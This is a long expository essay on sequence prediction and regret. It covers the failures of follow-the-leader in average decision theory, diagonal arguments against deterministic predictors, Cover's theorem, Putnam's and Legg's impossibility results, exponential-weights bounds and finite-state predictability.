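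The share of right guesses in a block tends to 2/3. At the start of a block, the leading bit is ahead by about a third of the rounds played so far, and the new block is about as long as all those rounds. The agent therefore guesses wrong for about the first third of the block, until the lead changes.

The agent's own running average is 2/3 only at the ends of blocks. Suppose a block ends after N rounds, and the agent was right in 2N/3 of them. It then gets about the next N/3 rounds wrong, so it has 2N/3 right guesses in 4N/3 rounds, an average of 1/2. The average climbs back to 2/3 by the end of the new block and then falls again, so it swings between 1/2 and 2/3 forever.

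This is hardly a failure when measured against the two constant strategies. De Rooij and colleagues prove that if each loss is between 0 and 1, the regret of follow-the-leader is at most the number of times the lead changes. Here the lead changes once per block, and an agent that starts with "always guess 1" is exactly 20 points behind the better constant strategy after 20 blocks, or about a million rounds. The agent's weakness is that its list of strategies leaves out copying the last bit.

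If the list also includes copying the last bit, the agent switches to that strategy and stays with it, because the strategy's average payoff tends to 1 while the constant strategies' averages never stay much above 2/3. The theorem still does not apply, since it requires every listed strategy's average to have a limit, but the agent does well anyway.

A larger margin makes matters worse for the list of two constant strategies, because the agent waits longer in each block. A short calculation puts its long-run share of right guesses at the ends of blocks at

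(2/3 − 2ε) / (1 − ε).

This is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 33% for ε = 0.2 and under 10% for ε = 0.3, where the agent changes its guess just before the bits change again. If ε is more than 1/3, the lead eventually stops getting large enough for the agent to switch, so it makes the same guess forever.

### The string that always contradicts the rule

The rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows the list, the margin and the starting strategy can write down in advance a string in which every bit is the opposite of the agent's guess. For the two constant strategies, ε = 0.1 and a first guess of 1, it begins

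0 11 00 11 00 111 0000 11111 000000 ...

The agent is never right on this string. The blocks grow because it takes more and more rounds to move an average by a fixed amount. Suppose that after T rounds the agent has just switched to "always guess 1", so the 1s are ahead by about 0.1T. The string continues with 0s. After m of them, the 0s are ahead by m − 0.1T, and the agent switches back once this is more than 0.1(T + m). That takes about

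m = 0.2T / 0.9

rounds, so the total length grows from T to

T × (1 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.22T.

At each switch, the strategy the agent adopts has been right in about 55% of the rounds and the one it drops in about 45%. By the next switch, these figures have reversed. The two averages keep swinging between these values and so have no limit, which means the example does not contradict the theorem. But after n rounds, the better of the two strategies has been right in at least half of them, so the agent's regret is at least n/2.

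The agent is still wrong in every round when the margin is smaller. With ε = 0.01, the total length grows by only about 2% from one switch to the next, and the accuracy of each constant strategy stays between 49.5% and 50.5%, which looks very much like convergence.

A formula in *The SMART approach to instance-optimal online learning* (2024) helps to explain why the margin cannot fix the problem. It expresses the cost of following the leader as a sum with one term per round, namely the total loss of the old leader minus that of the new one. A term is zero unless the lead changes, and without a margin it is never more than one point. The danger is that the lead may change very often, as it does on 0 11 00 11 00.... With a margin, switches are rare, but the agent is already εT points behind when it switches after T rounds. On the contradicting string with ε = 0.1, these costs form a geometric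 series:

0.1T × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + ...) ≈ 0.55T.

This is the entire score of the better constant strategy. Every deterministic predictor has a string that contradicts its guesses, so the solution is to randomise them.

### What a strategy would have earned

The comparison with the constant strategies makes sense only if the string is fixed. An opponent might instead compute the bits from whatever strategy the agent uses. If the agent had always guessed 1, this opponent would have produced only 0s, so "always guess 1" would have earned nothing either.

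The difference matters in what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The first option always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent judges the second option by what it was worth in each past round, given the agent's actual choice. Every time the agent takes the first option, the second appears to have been worth 1, so the agent soon switches. It ends up taking each option about half the time and earns about 1/4 per round.

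Demski's definition avoids this trap because it replaces the agent's strategy everywhere in the problem. If the agent had always taken the second option, it would have earned 0, so it keeps taking the first and earns 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality partly because minimising regret can lower the rewards the agent actually receives.

They also prove a guarantee about average rewards that holds even if the averages never converge. Suppose that in every round an efficient computation can identify an option that pays at least L_t. Then, in the long run, their agent's average reward is at least the average of the L_t. The doubling blocks and the string that contradicts Demski's rule are both easy to compute, so such an agent would eventually predict either one correctly in nearly every round, provided that its hypotheses have enough computing time.

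### Which sequence does a problem belong to?

In the bit-prediction game, the earlier rounds are the bits so far. Demski had a wider use in mind, in which n indexes separate decision problems rather than times. Someone then has to choose the sequence of problems, and the agent considers the others only to find a good strategy for the one it faces.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes the main example, counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. This is the earlier problem of the predictor and the coin toss, with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even (it is 8), so the predictor asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent that pays the $100 when the digit is even. ADT refuses to pay once it can compute the digit.

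Demski instead takes the sequence in which problem n uses the nth digit. The first ten decimals of pi are 1415926535, of which seven are odd and three even. An agent that always pays would earn

7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100 = $69,700

on these ten problems, or $6,970 on average, while an agent that always refuses would earn nothing. If half of all the digits are even, the average for paying tends to $4,950. Nobody has proved this about pi, so strictly speaking the theorem's condition on limits is an assumption here. The comparison itself is not delicate, because paying is better on average as long as more than about 1% of the digits are odd.

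This makes the agent's behaviour partly *updateless*, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned the digit. A commenter on Demski's post compared the averaging to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* contains the similar idea that if the position of the digit is a random variable, the choice of position works just like a coin toss.

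But if the sequence contains only the problems in which the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time, and the agent refuses. Demski compares this restricted sequence to a predictor that goes through the procedure only when it will make money, but the request about the 10,000th digit belongs to both sequences, and the agent's situation is the same in both.

The odds can change the answer even if both outcomes occur in the sequence. In *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, the predictor uses the first digit of a tower of five 2s (2 to the power of 65,536), which is 2. It asks for $10 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it pays $9 to an agent that would have paid. The post applies Benford's law, according to which small first digits are more common than large ones, and gets a probability of 39.11% for an even digit. Paying is then worth

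0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57.

If the digits were even half the time, as those of pi seem to be, paying would lose 50 cents on average. A commenter suggested asking why the predictor chose this number, and giving some weight to the possibility that it used a digit of pi. In average decision theory, this becomes the question of whether to put the problem in a sequence of first digits of huge powers, where the agent pays, or in a sequence of digits of pi, where it refuses.

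Some critics doubt that the problem is well defined. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether one should also pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone would compute what happens if 0 is odd. According to *should logical probabilities be updateless too*, the difficulty arises when the agent checks the digit itself. If the digit is odd, what the agent would have done after verifying that it is even may be undefined. A sequence of digits has the same difficulty, because the predictor must still work out, for every odd digit, what the agent would do if it were even.

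Demski likened the choice of sequence to the choice of a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. As a rule of thumb, he suggested using the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to. He also considered guaranteeing good behaviour on many sequences at once, which seemed possible to him if none of them is part of another. Counterfactual mugging does not meet this condition, because the even digits are part of the sequence of all digits. A "universal problem sequence" would settle the matter for every problem, but he did not expect anyone to find a good definition of one.

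About six months later, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* described an approach that does not require averaging over a sequence of similar problems. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy, which can use the results of a much longer run. If the first run is too short to compute the digit, paying looks like the better policy, so the agent adopts it. According to the post, this improves on average decision theory because the answer no longer depends on an arbitrary placement in a sequence.

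However, someone must now choose the length of the short run. If it is too long, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, but if it is too short, the inductor's beliefs may not be sensible yet and the agent may choose a bad policy. If the short run grows more slowly from problem to problem, the agent can pay on digits that are easier to compute, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. The post gives no principle for making this trade-off.

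## Why no predictor is best on every sequence

The string that defeats average decision theory is one case of a construction that works against any deterministic predictor. Write p(x) for the predictor's guess after it has seen the string x. Let the first bit be the opposite of its first guess, the second bit the opposite of its guess after that first bit, and so on:

x_1 = 1 − p(no bits), x_2 = 1 − p(x_1), x_3 = 1 − p(x_1 x_2), ...

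The predictor is wrong in every round. Mathematicians call this construction a diagonal argument, after Cantor's proof that any list of infinite bit strings omits the string whose nth bit differs from the nth bit of the nth string on the list.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable string on which all its guesses are wrong, because a program can run the predictor on the bits so far, output the opposite of its guess, and repeat. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that this program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor's own, so every simple predictor fails on some simple string. A predictor that always guesses 1 fails on 0000..., and one that guesses 1 first and then copies the last bit fails on 010101....

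Merhav and Feder recommend randomising the guesses, which helps to a limited extent. Suppose the agent guesses 1 with some probability that depends on the bits so far, and each bit is the one the agent is less likely to guess, or either bit if the two are equally likely. The expected loss is then at least 1/2 in every round, so the expected number of errors in n rounds is at least n/2. Ryabko notes that under log loss the agent loses at least 1 per round on this string, because it never gives the bit that occurs a probability above 1/2.

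This string is also computable, apart from one complication. A program can calculate the agent's probability to any accuracy, but it may never determine whether a value extremely close to 1/2 is above or below 1/2. Legg's solution is to use an estimate. If the estimate in round t is accurate to within 1/2^t, the agent guesses the chosen bit with a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/2^t. These margins add up to at most 1 over all rounds, so the agent's expected number of errors is still at least n/2 − 1.

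So if the string can be anything, no agent can guarantee fewer expected errors than one that tosses a fair coin for every guess.

### Every predictor has the same average

*A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) begins with the fact that every predictor makes n/2 errors on average over the 2^n strings of n bits.

This holds because, for any round and any bits before it, half of the strings that begin with those bits continue with 0 and half with 1. If the predictor guesses 1 with probability q, its expected loss in that round is q on the first half and 1 − q on the second, which averages to 1/2 for any q. Its expected total loss over n rounds, averaged over all strings of length n, is therefore n/2.

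For n = 3, here are the errors of two predictors, "always guess 1" and "copy the last bit", which guesses 1 in the first round:

| String | Errors of "always guess 1" | Errors of "copy the last bit" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Copying the last bit makes three fewer errors in total on 000 and 100, but one more on each of 010, 011 and 101. Each predictor makes no errors on one string, one error on three strings, two errors on three strings and three errors on one. Every deterministic predictor has the same counts, because its guess and whether that guess was right determine the bit. Each pattern of right and wrong guesses therefore belongs to exactly one string.

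One predictor dominates another if it does at least as well on every string and better on at least one. No predictor is dominated, because the one dominating it would have a lower average error, and all predictors have the same average error over all strings of a given length. Discarding dominated predictors therefore eliminates none, not even "always guess 1" or a predictor that looks for patterns and then bets against them.

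For infinite sequences, if finitely many errors don't count, the test fails in the opposite way, because every deterministic predictor is dominated by another. Suppose a predictor succeeds on a sequence if it is right in every round from some point on. Copying the last bit then dominates "always guess 1", because it succeeds on every sequence that ends in 1s for ever and also on every sequence that ends in 0s for ever. More generally, take any deterministic predictor p, and let x be the sequence on which p is wrong in every round. Another predictor q guesses the bits of x for as long as the data agree with x, and guesses as p does after the first disagreement. On x, q succeeds and p fails. On any other sequence, q differs from p in only finitely many rounds, so it succeeds wherever p does.

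For example, if p always guesses 1, the rival guesses 0 until the first 1 appears and guesses 1 from then on. On strings of three bits, the rival makes four fewer errors in total on 000 and 001, and one more error on each of the four strings that begin with 1. Over an infinite sequence, one extra error doesn't count against the rival, but its gain on 0000... still counts because p is wrong on every bit and the rival is never wrong.

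Every predictor is undominated over a fixed number of rounds, and none is undominated in the long run, so neither result helps anyone choose a predictor. It also follows that no method can succeed on the widest range of sequences, which agrees with Belot's finding that no approach dominates all others.

The equal averages depend on giving every string the same weight, which means assuming that the bits are fair coin flips. Suppose instead that each possible number of 1s is equally likely. Then 000 and 111 have probability 1/4 each, and the other six strings have 1/12 each. "Always guess 1" still makes 1.5 errors on average, but copying the last bit now makes only 7/6, or about 1.17. Copying does better because a 1 in the first round now raises the probability of a 1 in the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

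Schurz favours weights of this kind. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict them. Its other main point is that the averaging results compare two methods only by their expected performance. They do not rule out useful relationships between the errors of different methods. For example, one method might stay close to the better of two others on every string, even though all three have the same average.

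### Which error profiles are possible

A predictor's error profile, φ, gives its expected number of errors on each string of length n. The average of φ over all these strings must be n/2. In 1965, Thomas Cover asked the converse question of whether, given a tolerated number of errors for each string, a predictor with that profile exists.

His answer concerns *stable* profiles, where changing a single bit of the string changes φ by at most 1. A stable φ is the error profile of some randomised predictor if and only if its average over all strings is n/2.

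Rakhlin and Sridharan give the predictor explicitly. Before each round, it averages φ over all the ways in which the string could continue, first with 0 as the next bit and then with 1. Call these averages M0 and M1. The predictor guesses 1 with probability

1/2 + (M0 − M1)/2,

which lies between 0 and 1 because φ is stable. It leans towards the bit after which φ allows fewer errors.

We can prove this by tracking the average of φ over all strings that are still possible. Before each round, the average is (M0 + M1)/2. If the next bit is 0, it becomes M0, a change of (M0 − M1)/2. The expected loss in that round is the probability of having guessed 1, which is 1/2 plus that change. Similarly, if the next bit is 1, the expected loss is 1/2 plus the change in the average. Over n rounds, the expected loss is therefore n/2 plus the total change. The average starts at n/2 and ends at the value of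 φ for the actual string, so the predictor's expected number of errors is exactly that value. The predictor treats future bits as random, but the proof does not depend on where they come from.

For example, suppose we want to do nearly as well as the better of the two constant strategies on every string of three bits. The better one makes no errors on 000 and 111 and one error on each of the other six strings, an average of 0.75. The required average is 1.5, so we must allow 0.75 more errors on every string:

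φ = 0.75 on 000 and 111, and 1.75 on the rest.

The predictor chooses its first prediction by tossing a fair coin. In the second round, it predicts a repeat of the first bit with probability 0.75. In the third, it predicts another repeat if the first two bits agree and tosses a fair coin if they don't. Its expected losses in the three rounds are 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on 111, and 0.5, 0.25 and 1 on 110. The totals are 0.75 and 1.75, as specified.

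For long strings, the predictor needs an allowance of about 0.4√n errors, or 40 errors in 10,000 rounds. If 30% of those bits are 1s, it is wrong about 30.4% of the time, although it doesn't know the percentage in advance. No deterministic predictor can do this, because each is wrong in every round on some string, while one of the two constant strategies is right at least half the time on that same string.

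Stability is sufficient but not necessary. Copying the last bit is a valid predictor, but in the table its errors rise from 1 to 3 when 000 changes to 010. The construction requires only that M0 and M1 never differ by more than 1, which holds for copying.

Cover's theorem lets a designer choose which strings to predict well, but reducing errors on some strings increases them on others. Rakhlin and Sridharan suggest making φ small on the strings one expects to meet and larger on the rest. They mention the "mind-reading machines" that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the 1950s to guess a human player's next choice between two options. By some accounts, the machines consistently guessed right more than half the time against untrained players, which was possible only because people are bad at producing random bits.

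### Putnam's argument against a universal method

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted an inductive logic with formal rules for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam interpreted this goal as a "universal learning machine" and argued in 1963 that no such machine can exist, as Sterkenburg (2018) relates in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*.

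Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents Putnam's argument as a conflict between two conditions on a prediction method. The first is that the method must eventually detect every computable pattern, so that on any computable sequence the probability it gives to the bit that occurs approaches 1. The second is that the method must be computable. No method meets both, because for every computable method there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the bit that occurs a probability noticeably above 1/2.

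Either condition is easy to meet alone. Forecasting 1/2 for ever is computable. Learning by enumeration, which Belot describes in *Mechanical Turkeys*, detects every computable pattern. The learner has a list of possible sequences and always predicts with the first one that fits the data. If the true sequence is 50th on the list, each of the 49 before it either matches it for ever or leads to at most one wrong prediction before the learner discards it. The learner is therefore wrong at most 49 times.

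All programs can be numbered, so a list of all computable sequences exists. But no program can print exactly this list, because it would have to leave out the programs that get stuck and never output their next bit. Enumeration on this list is therefore a well-defined rule that no computer can carry out. The sequence that contradicts its every prediction is not computable either, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply to the rule. Solomonoff's mixture of all computable predictors avoids the argument in the same way.

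In Putnam's argument, each computable method misses a pattern of its own, rather than one that every method misses. One can extend the method to cover that pattern, but the extended method is also computable, so it has a new contradicting sequence.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

A predictor learns a sequence if it is right in every round from some point on. Since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, one could settle for learning the simple ones. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that implements it. He proves that a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must have complexity at least n, up to an additive constant.

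For any predictor of complexity k, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. This sequence has complexity at most k + c, where c is the length of the code that flips the guesses. The predictor never learns this sequence, so if it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then k + c must be greater than n.

A predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn to predict every infinite sequence that a program of up to n bits prints. Legg's example is a predictor with one number built in, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing for ever. Before predicting bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then guesses the next bit of a program whose output matches the bits seen so far. Without h, it could not tell whether a program that had stopped printing would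 ever print again, and it might wait for ever. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) such programs, so writing h down takes about n bits, which accounts for most of the predictor's complexity.

The theorem is about learning *all* sequences up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. For instance, "always guess 0" learns any sequence of a billion arbitrary bits followed by 0s forever.

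Powerful predictors exist, but Legg also shows that beyond some value of n, a given consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one for a very large n, then print the predictor. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, which the earlier theorem rules out. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems.

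### Are the bad strings contrived?

Strings designed to contradict a predictor come up in games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the second player is trying to produce exactly such a string. The claim that these strings don't come up in practice is more plausible when the bits don't come from an opponent, but anyone who relies on it must say which strings to exclude.

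For every string, some predictor guesses every bit wrong, so excluding all strings that contradict some predictor would leave none. Many of these strings, such as 0000... and 010101..., are also natural.

Excluding the one sequence that contradicts the agent's predictor at every round still leaves almost all of the predictor's failures. If a deterministic predictor is right from round m onwards, the first m − 1 bits determine the rest of the sequence. It therefore succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many sequences, and a fair coin produces one of them with probability zero. Belot concludes that failure is incomparably more common than success for every method. This is less damaging than it sounds, because most of the sequences on which a predictor fails have no pattern for any predictor to find.

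A more principled restriction excludes sequences that are too hard to compute. Legg considers those for which some program prints the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. One fixed, simple predictor learns them all. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts the next bit using the first one that fits the data. The sequence that contradicts this predictor takes too long to compute, so the restriction excludes it.

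After only 20 bits, the predictor needs up to about 4.4 trillion steps for a single guess. It succeeds because it has far more computing time than the source. If both have the same time limit, a sequence can again contradict every guess, because flipping each guess takes almost no extra time and so the sequence is about as fast to compute as the guesses themselves. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, but admits that this makes the analysis much harder.

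Someone therefore has to decide which sequences to take seriously, since the mathematics does not determine the choice. Sterkenburg finds even the assumption that the source is computable hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' computability restrictions. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot considers inquiry without any such commitments a fantasy, because someone who gave every similarity and difference equal importance could form no coherent expectations about the future.

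A claim that a predictor is optimal must therefore rest on an assumption about the source or on a choice of predictors to compare it with. Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k 1s in n rounds, relies on an assumption about the source. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with the same probability, the forecasts converge to that probability with probability 1. Laplace applied the rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, although sunrises on different days are clearly not independent, and Ryabko notes that such a guarantee no longer applies when its assumption is false. The other option is to allow any string and guarantee only that the predictor does nearly as well as the members of a benchmark class, as Cover's predictor does for the two constant strategies.

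## Regret: matching the best of a given set of predictors

Cover's predictor keeps up with the better of two constant strategies on every string, but it has to average over all the ways in which the string could continue. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, generalise the idea to any finite benchmark class. Their optimal method also looks ahead over all the remaining rounds, which is usually too expensive, so they analyse simpler methods that keep one number, a weight, for each predictor. The standard method of this kind is called exponential weights. (The literature calls the members of the class "experts", as if the agent listened to several weather forecasters every morning.)

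### Exponential weights

The agent gives each of the N predictors a weight of 1 and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and make its guess.
2. Observe the bit.
3. Multiply the weight of every predictor that guessed wrong by e^(−η).

The positive number η is the learning rate. The larger it is, the faster the agent abandons a predictor that makes errors. If a predictor randomises its own guesses and has an expected loss of ℓ in a round, the factor is e^(−ηℓ).

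Suppose the predictors are "always guess 1" and "always guess 0", the bits are 110, and η = ln 2, so that each error halves a predictor's weight:

| Round | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "always 0" | Agent's probability of guessing 1 | Bit | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 |

The agent's expected total loss is 49/30, or about 1.63. "Always guess 1" lost 1 point, so the expected regret is about 0.63. Half of the agent's loss comes from the last round, when it was fairly confident in the wrong guess.

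### The bound and its proof

Let L be the agent's expected total loss after T rounds and L* the total loss of the best predictor in the class. If η = √(8 ln N / T), then on every string of T bits

L − L* ≤ √( (T/2) ln N ).

The proof tracks the total weight of all the predictors, which is N at the start. In any round, the agent's expected loss p is the share of the total weight that belongs to predictors that guess wrong. Their weights shrink by the factor e^(−η) and the others stay the same, so the round multiplies the total weight by

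1 − p + p e^(−η) ≤ e^(−ηp + η²/8).

The inequality is a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma. In the first round of the example, its two sides are 0.75 and about 0.751. Multiplying over all T rounds shows that the final total weight is at most N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But the best predictor alone still has a weight of e^(−ηL*), and the total cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

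L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term accounts for learning slowly and shrinks as η rises, while the second accounts for overreacting to single errors and grows. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is √((T/2) ln N).

The proof assumes nothing about the bits. They may have no limiting frequency, and an opponent may choose them after seeing the weights, provided the opponent cannot see the agent's random choice in advance.

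With two predictors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59 errors, or 0.6% of the rounds. The learning rate is about 0.024, so each error reduces a predictor's weight by about 2.3%. The following table gives the bound for other cases.

| Predictors | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 (5.9%) | 59 (0.6%) | 589 (0.06%) |
| 1,000 | 19 (19%) | 186 (1.9%) | 1,858 (0.2%) |
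| 1,000,000 | 26 (26%) | 263 (2.6%) | 2,628 (0.3%) |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √((T/2) ln N) by a constant factor when N and T are both large. They consider predictors that guess by independent coin flips. If the bits are also fair coin flips, every agent and every predictor makes T/2 errors on average, but the best of the N predictors makes about √((T/2) ln N) fewer. The bound can be improved somewhat for small classes. For example, Cover's predictor needs an allowance of only 40 errors in 10,000 rounds against the two constant strategies.

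The regret can also be much smaller if the best predictor is good. A relative of exponential weights, tuned to the best predictor's loss, has a regret of at most

√( L* ln N ) + (log₂ N)/2,

"How to Use Expert Advice", by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, shows that a forecaster can guarantee lower regret if it knows in advance that the best predictor will make few errors. With two predictors, one of which makes only 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, the bound on expected regret is about 9 errors instead of 59.

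The learning rate depends on T, which the agent may not know. The agent can guess a value for T, then double the guess and restart with equal weights each time the game runs longer than guessed. The regrets of the successive stages form a geometric series, so the total is at most about 3.4 times the original bound. Another solution needs no learning rate. In the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a family of rules, the simplest of which weights each predictor by the agent's regret against it so far, or by zero if that regret is negative. Its regret is at most √(TN) after any number of rounds T. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is 141 errors with two predictors but 3,162 with 1,000, so the rule is better suited to small sets of predictors.

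### Why the guesses must be random

Without randomisation, the natural rule is to make the guess backed by more than half of the total weight. This works well if one predictor is perfect. With N predictors, an agent that follows the majority of those that have never been wrong makes at most log₂ N errors, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining predictors. With 1,000 predictors, that is at most 9 errors.

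If no predictor is perfect, the agent has to reduce weights instead of eliminating predictors. When it halves the weight of each predictor that errs, it makes at most

2.41 × (L* + log₂ N)

errors. A gentler reduction brings the factor down towards 2, and no deterministic rule can do better than that. On the string that contradicts its every guess, the agent makes T errors, while one of the two constant strategies makes at most T/2. If the best predictor is wrong 30% of the time, a factor of 2 allows the agent to be wrong 60% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

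Randomising only when the evidence is tied is not enough either. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) considers an agent that guesses the more frequent bit so far and tosses a coin when the counts are equal. On 010101..., the counts are equal before every odd round, so the agent is wrong in half of those rounds. Before every even round, 0 is ahead by one and the next bit is 1, so the agent is always wrong. It is therefore wrong in 75% of all rounds, whereas always guessing the same bit would be wrong in only 50%. To avoid this, the agent has to change its probability of guessing a bit gradually as that bit gains or loses its lead.

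An opponent who always chooses the bit that the agent is less likely to guess can still cause at least 5,000 expected errors in 10,000 rounds. But since the agent's regret is at most 59, both predictors on its list must have made at least 4,941 errors on the same string. The opponent can cause this many errors only with a string that no predictor on the list predicts much better than chance.

### Following an average that never settles

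Sublinear regret allows the average losses of the agent and of the best predictor to oscillate forever. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* sets the stronger goal that the gap between these averages shrink to zero at the same rate for all strings, so the agent can know in advance how many rounds it needs to bring the gap below a given size. The methods above meet this goal for finite classes.

On the blocks of doubling length, the average loss of the better constant strategy keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 1/2. Exponential weights follows this movement closely, since it can be neither much worse than the better strategy nor better than it. It cannot be better because each round multiplies the total weight by at least e^(−ηp), so the final total is at least N e^(−ηL). No predictor has a weight above e^(−ηL*), so the total is also at most N e^(−ηL*), and therefore L ≥ L*. In a game of 10,000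 rounds, the agent's expected number of errors thus stays between 0 and 59 above that of the currently better constant strategy.

Feder and colleagues prove the same for a game without a fixed length. Their agent guesses the more frequent bit if it is clearly ahead and randomises if the counts are nearly balanced. The range in which it randomises narrows as the game goes on. After n rounds, its expected number of errors exceeds that of the better constant strategy by at most √(n + 1) + 1/2. They point out that the difference between the two error rates always converges to zero, even if neither rate converges.

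Now take the string on which average decision theory with ε = 0.1 is wrong in every round:

0 11 00 11 00 111 0000 11111 000000 ...

The better constant strategy is wrong in 4,905 of the first 10,000 rounds, so exponential weights with the same two strategies makes at most 4,964 errors in expectation. As the string continues, the better strategy's error rate keeps moving between about 45% and 50%, and the agent's error rate moves with it.

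About 50% is a poor result for such a regular string, but adding better predictors to the list can improve it. A predictor that copies the last bit makes 37 or 38 errors in these 10,000 rounds, depending on its first guess. Adding it as a third predictor raises the bound on the regret from 59 to 74 but lowers the agent's expected number of errors to at most 112.

In bit prediction, an agent that randomises does not need the margin ε used in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, because it shifts weight gradually between strategies instead of deciding when a lead is large enough to justify a switch. The averages also no longer need to have limits. But exponential weights compares all strategies on the bits that actually occurred, so its guarantee does not extend to problems in which a different strategy would have led to different bits.

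### Countably many predictors

The list does not have to be finite if the predictors start with unequal weights. Give predictor i a starting weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The same proof then gives, for every predictor i,

L − L_i ≤ ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT/8,

where L_i is that predictor's total loss. With η = √(8/T), the right-hand side is (1 + ln(1/w_i)) × √(T/8).

For example, the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is then 60 more errors than the first predictor, 361 more than the hundredth and 1,012 more than the millionth. The bound grows slowly down the list because it depends on a predictor's weight only through its logarithm.

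The regret per round tends to zero against each predictor, but not at the same rate for all of them. However large T is, an infinite list may contain a predictor with a tiny weight that happens to guess the first T bits correctly. So no fixed number of rounds guarantees that the regret per round is small against every predictor.

The choice of η is also harder. An agent that knew which rival would be best could set η = √(8 ln(1/w_i)/T) and get a bound of √((T/2) ln(1/w_i)), but no single learning rate suits every rival. Hutter and Poland (2005) note that the natural choice, the square root of a rival's complexity divided by the current loss, makes this kind of method hard to analyse, and that nobody had proved bounds for it with arbitrary weights. They instead study an agent that adds random noise to each predictor's record and follows the predictor that then looks best. They prove bounds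 for this method with an adaptive learning rate, including for countable lists.

### Predictors with a finite memory

Feder and colleagues use the class of predictors with finite memory as their benchmark, which is less arbitrary than listing a few rules. Such a predictor has S internal states. A fixed table gives its next state from its current state and the new bit, and its guess depends only on its current state. A constant strategy needs one state, copying the last bit or alternating needs two, and repeating 001 needs three.

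They define the *finite-state predictability* of a sequence x as

π(x) = limit as S → ∞ of [ upper limit as n → ∞ of the lowest error rate of any S-state predictor on the first n bits ].

This number exists for every sequence, even if the error rates do not converge, because it uses their upper limit. It is 0 if finite memory is enough for near-perfect prediction, and 1/2 if finite memory does not help. It is 0 for both the doubling blocks and the string on which average decision theory fails, since copying the last bit almost always predicts the next one correctly.

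For a fixed S, exponential weights does nearly as well as the best S-state predictor. There are S^(2S) tables and 2^S ways to assign guesses to the states. For S = 3, there are 5,832 predictors, and the bound is 208 extra errors in 10,000 rounds. For S = 10, the bound is still only 515, but there are about 10²³ predictors, too many for any computer to run.

Feder and colleagues found a much cheaper method. An agent can sort the rounds by the last k bits and keep a separate count of 0s and 1s for each of the 2^k possible contexts. If 1 has usually followed 010, for instance, the agent will probably guess 1 after 010. They prove that the best predictor of this kind has an error rate at most

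√( ln S / (2(k + 1)) )

above that of the best S-state predictor. As k grows, looking at recent bits is therefore as good as any other use of a finite memory. But this guarantee is slow to take effect. To get within 10 percentage points of every two-state predictor, it requires k = 34, which means about 17 billion contexts.

The agent must also increase k as the game goes on, but slowly enough that each context occurs often. The Lempel-Ziv data compression algorithm can do this automatically. It cuts a string into phrases, each the shortest that has not appeared before. For example, it cuts 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. The agent's context for each guess is the part of the current phrase it has already seen. Longer contexts become available as the phrases grow.

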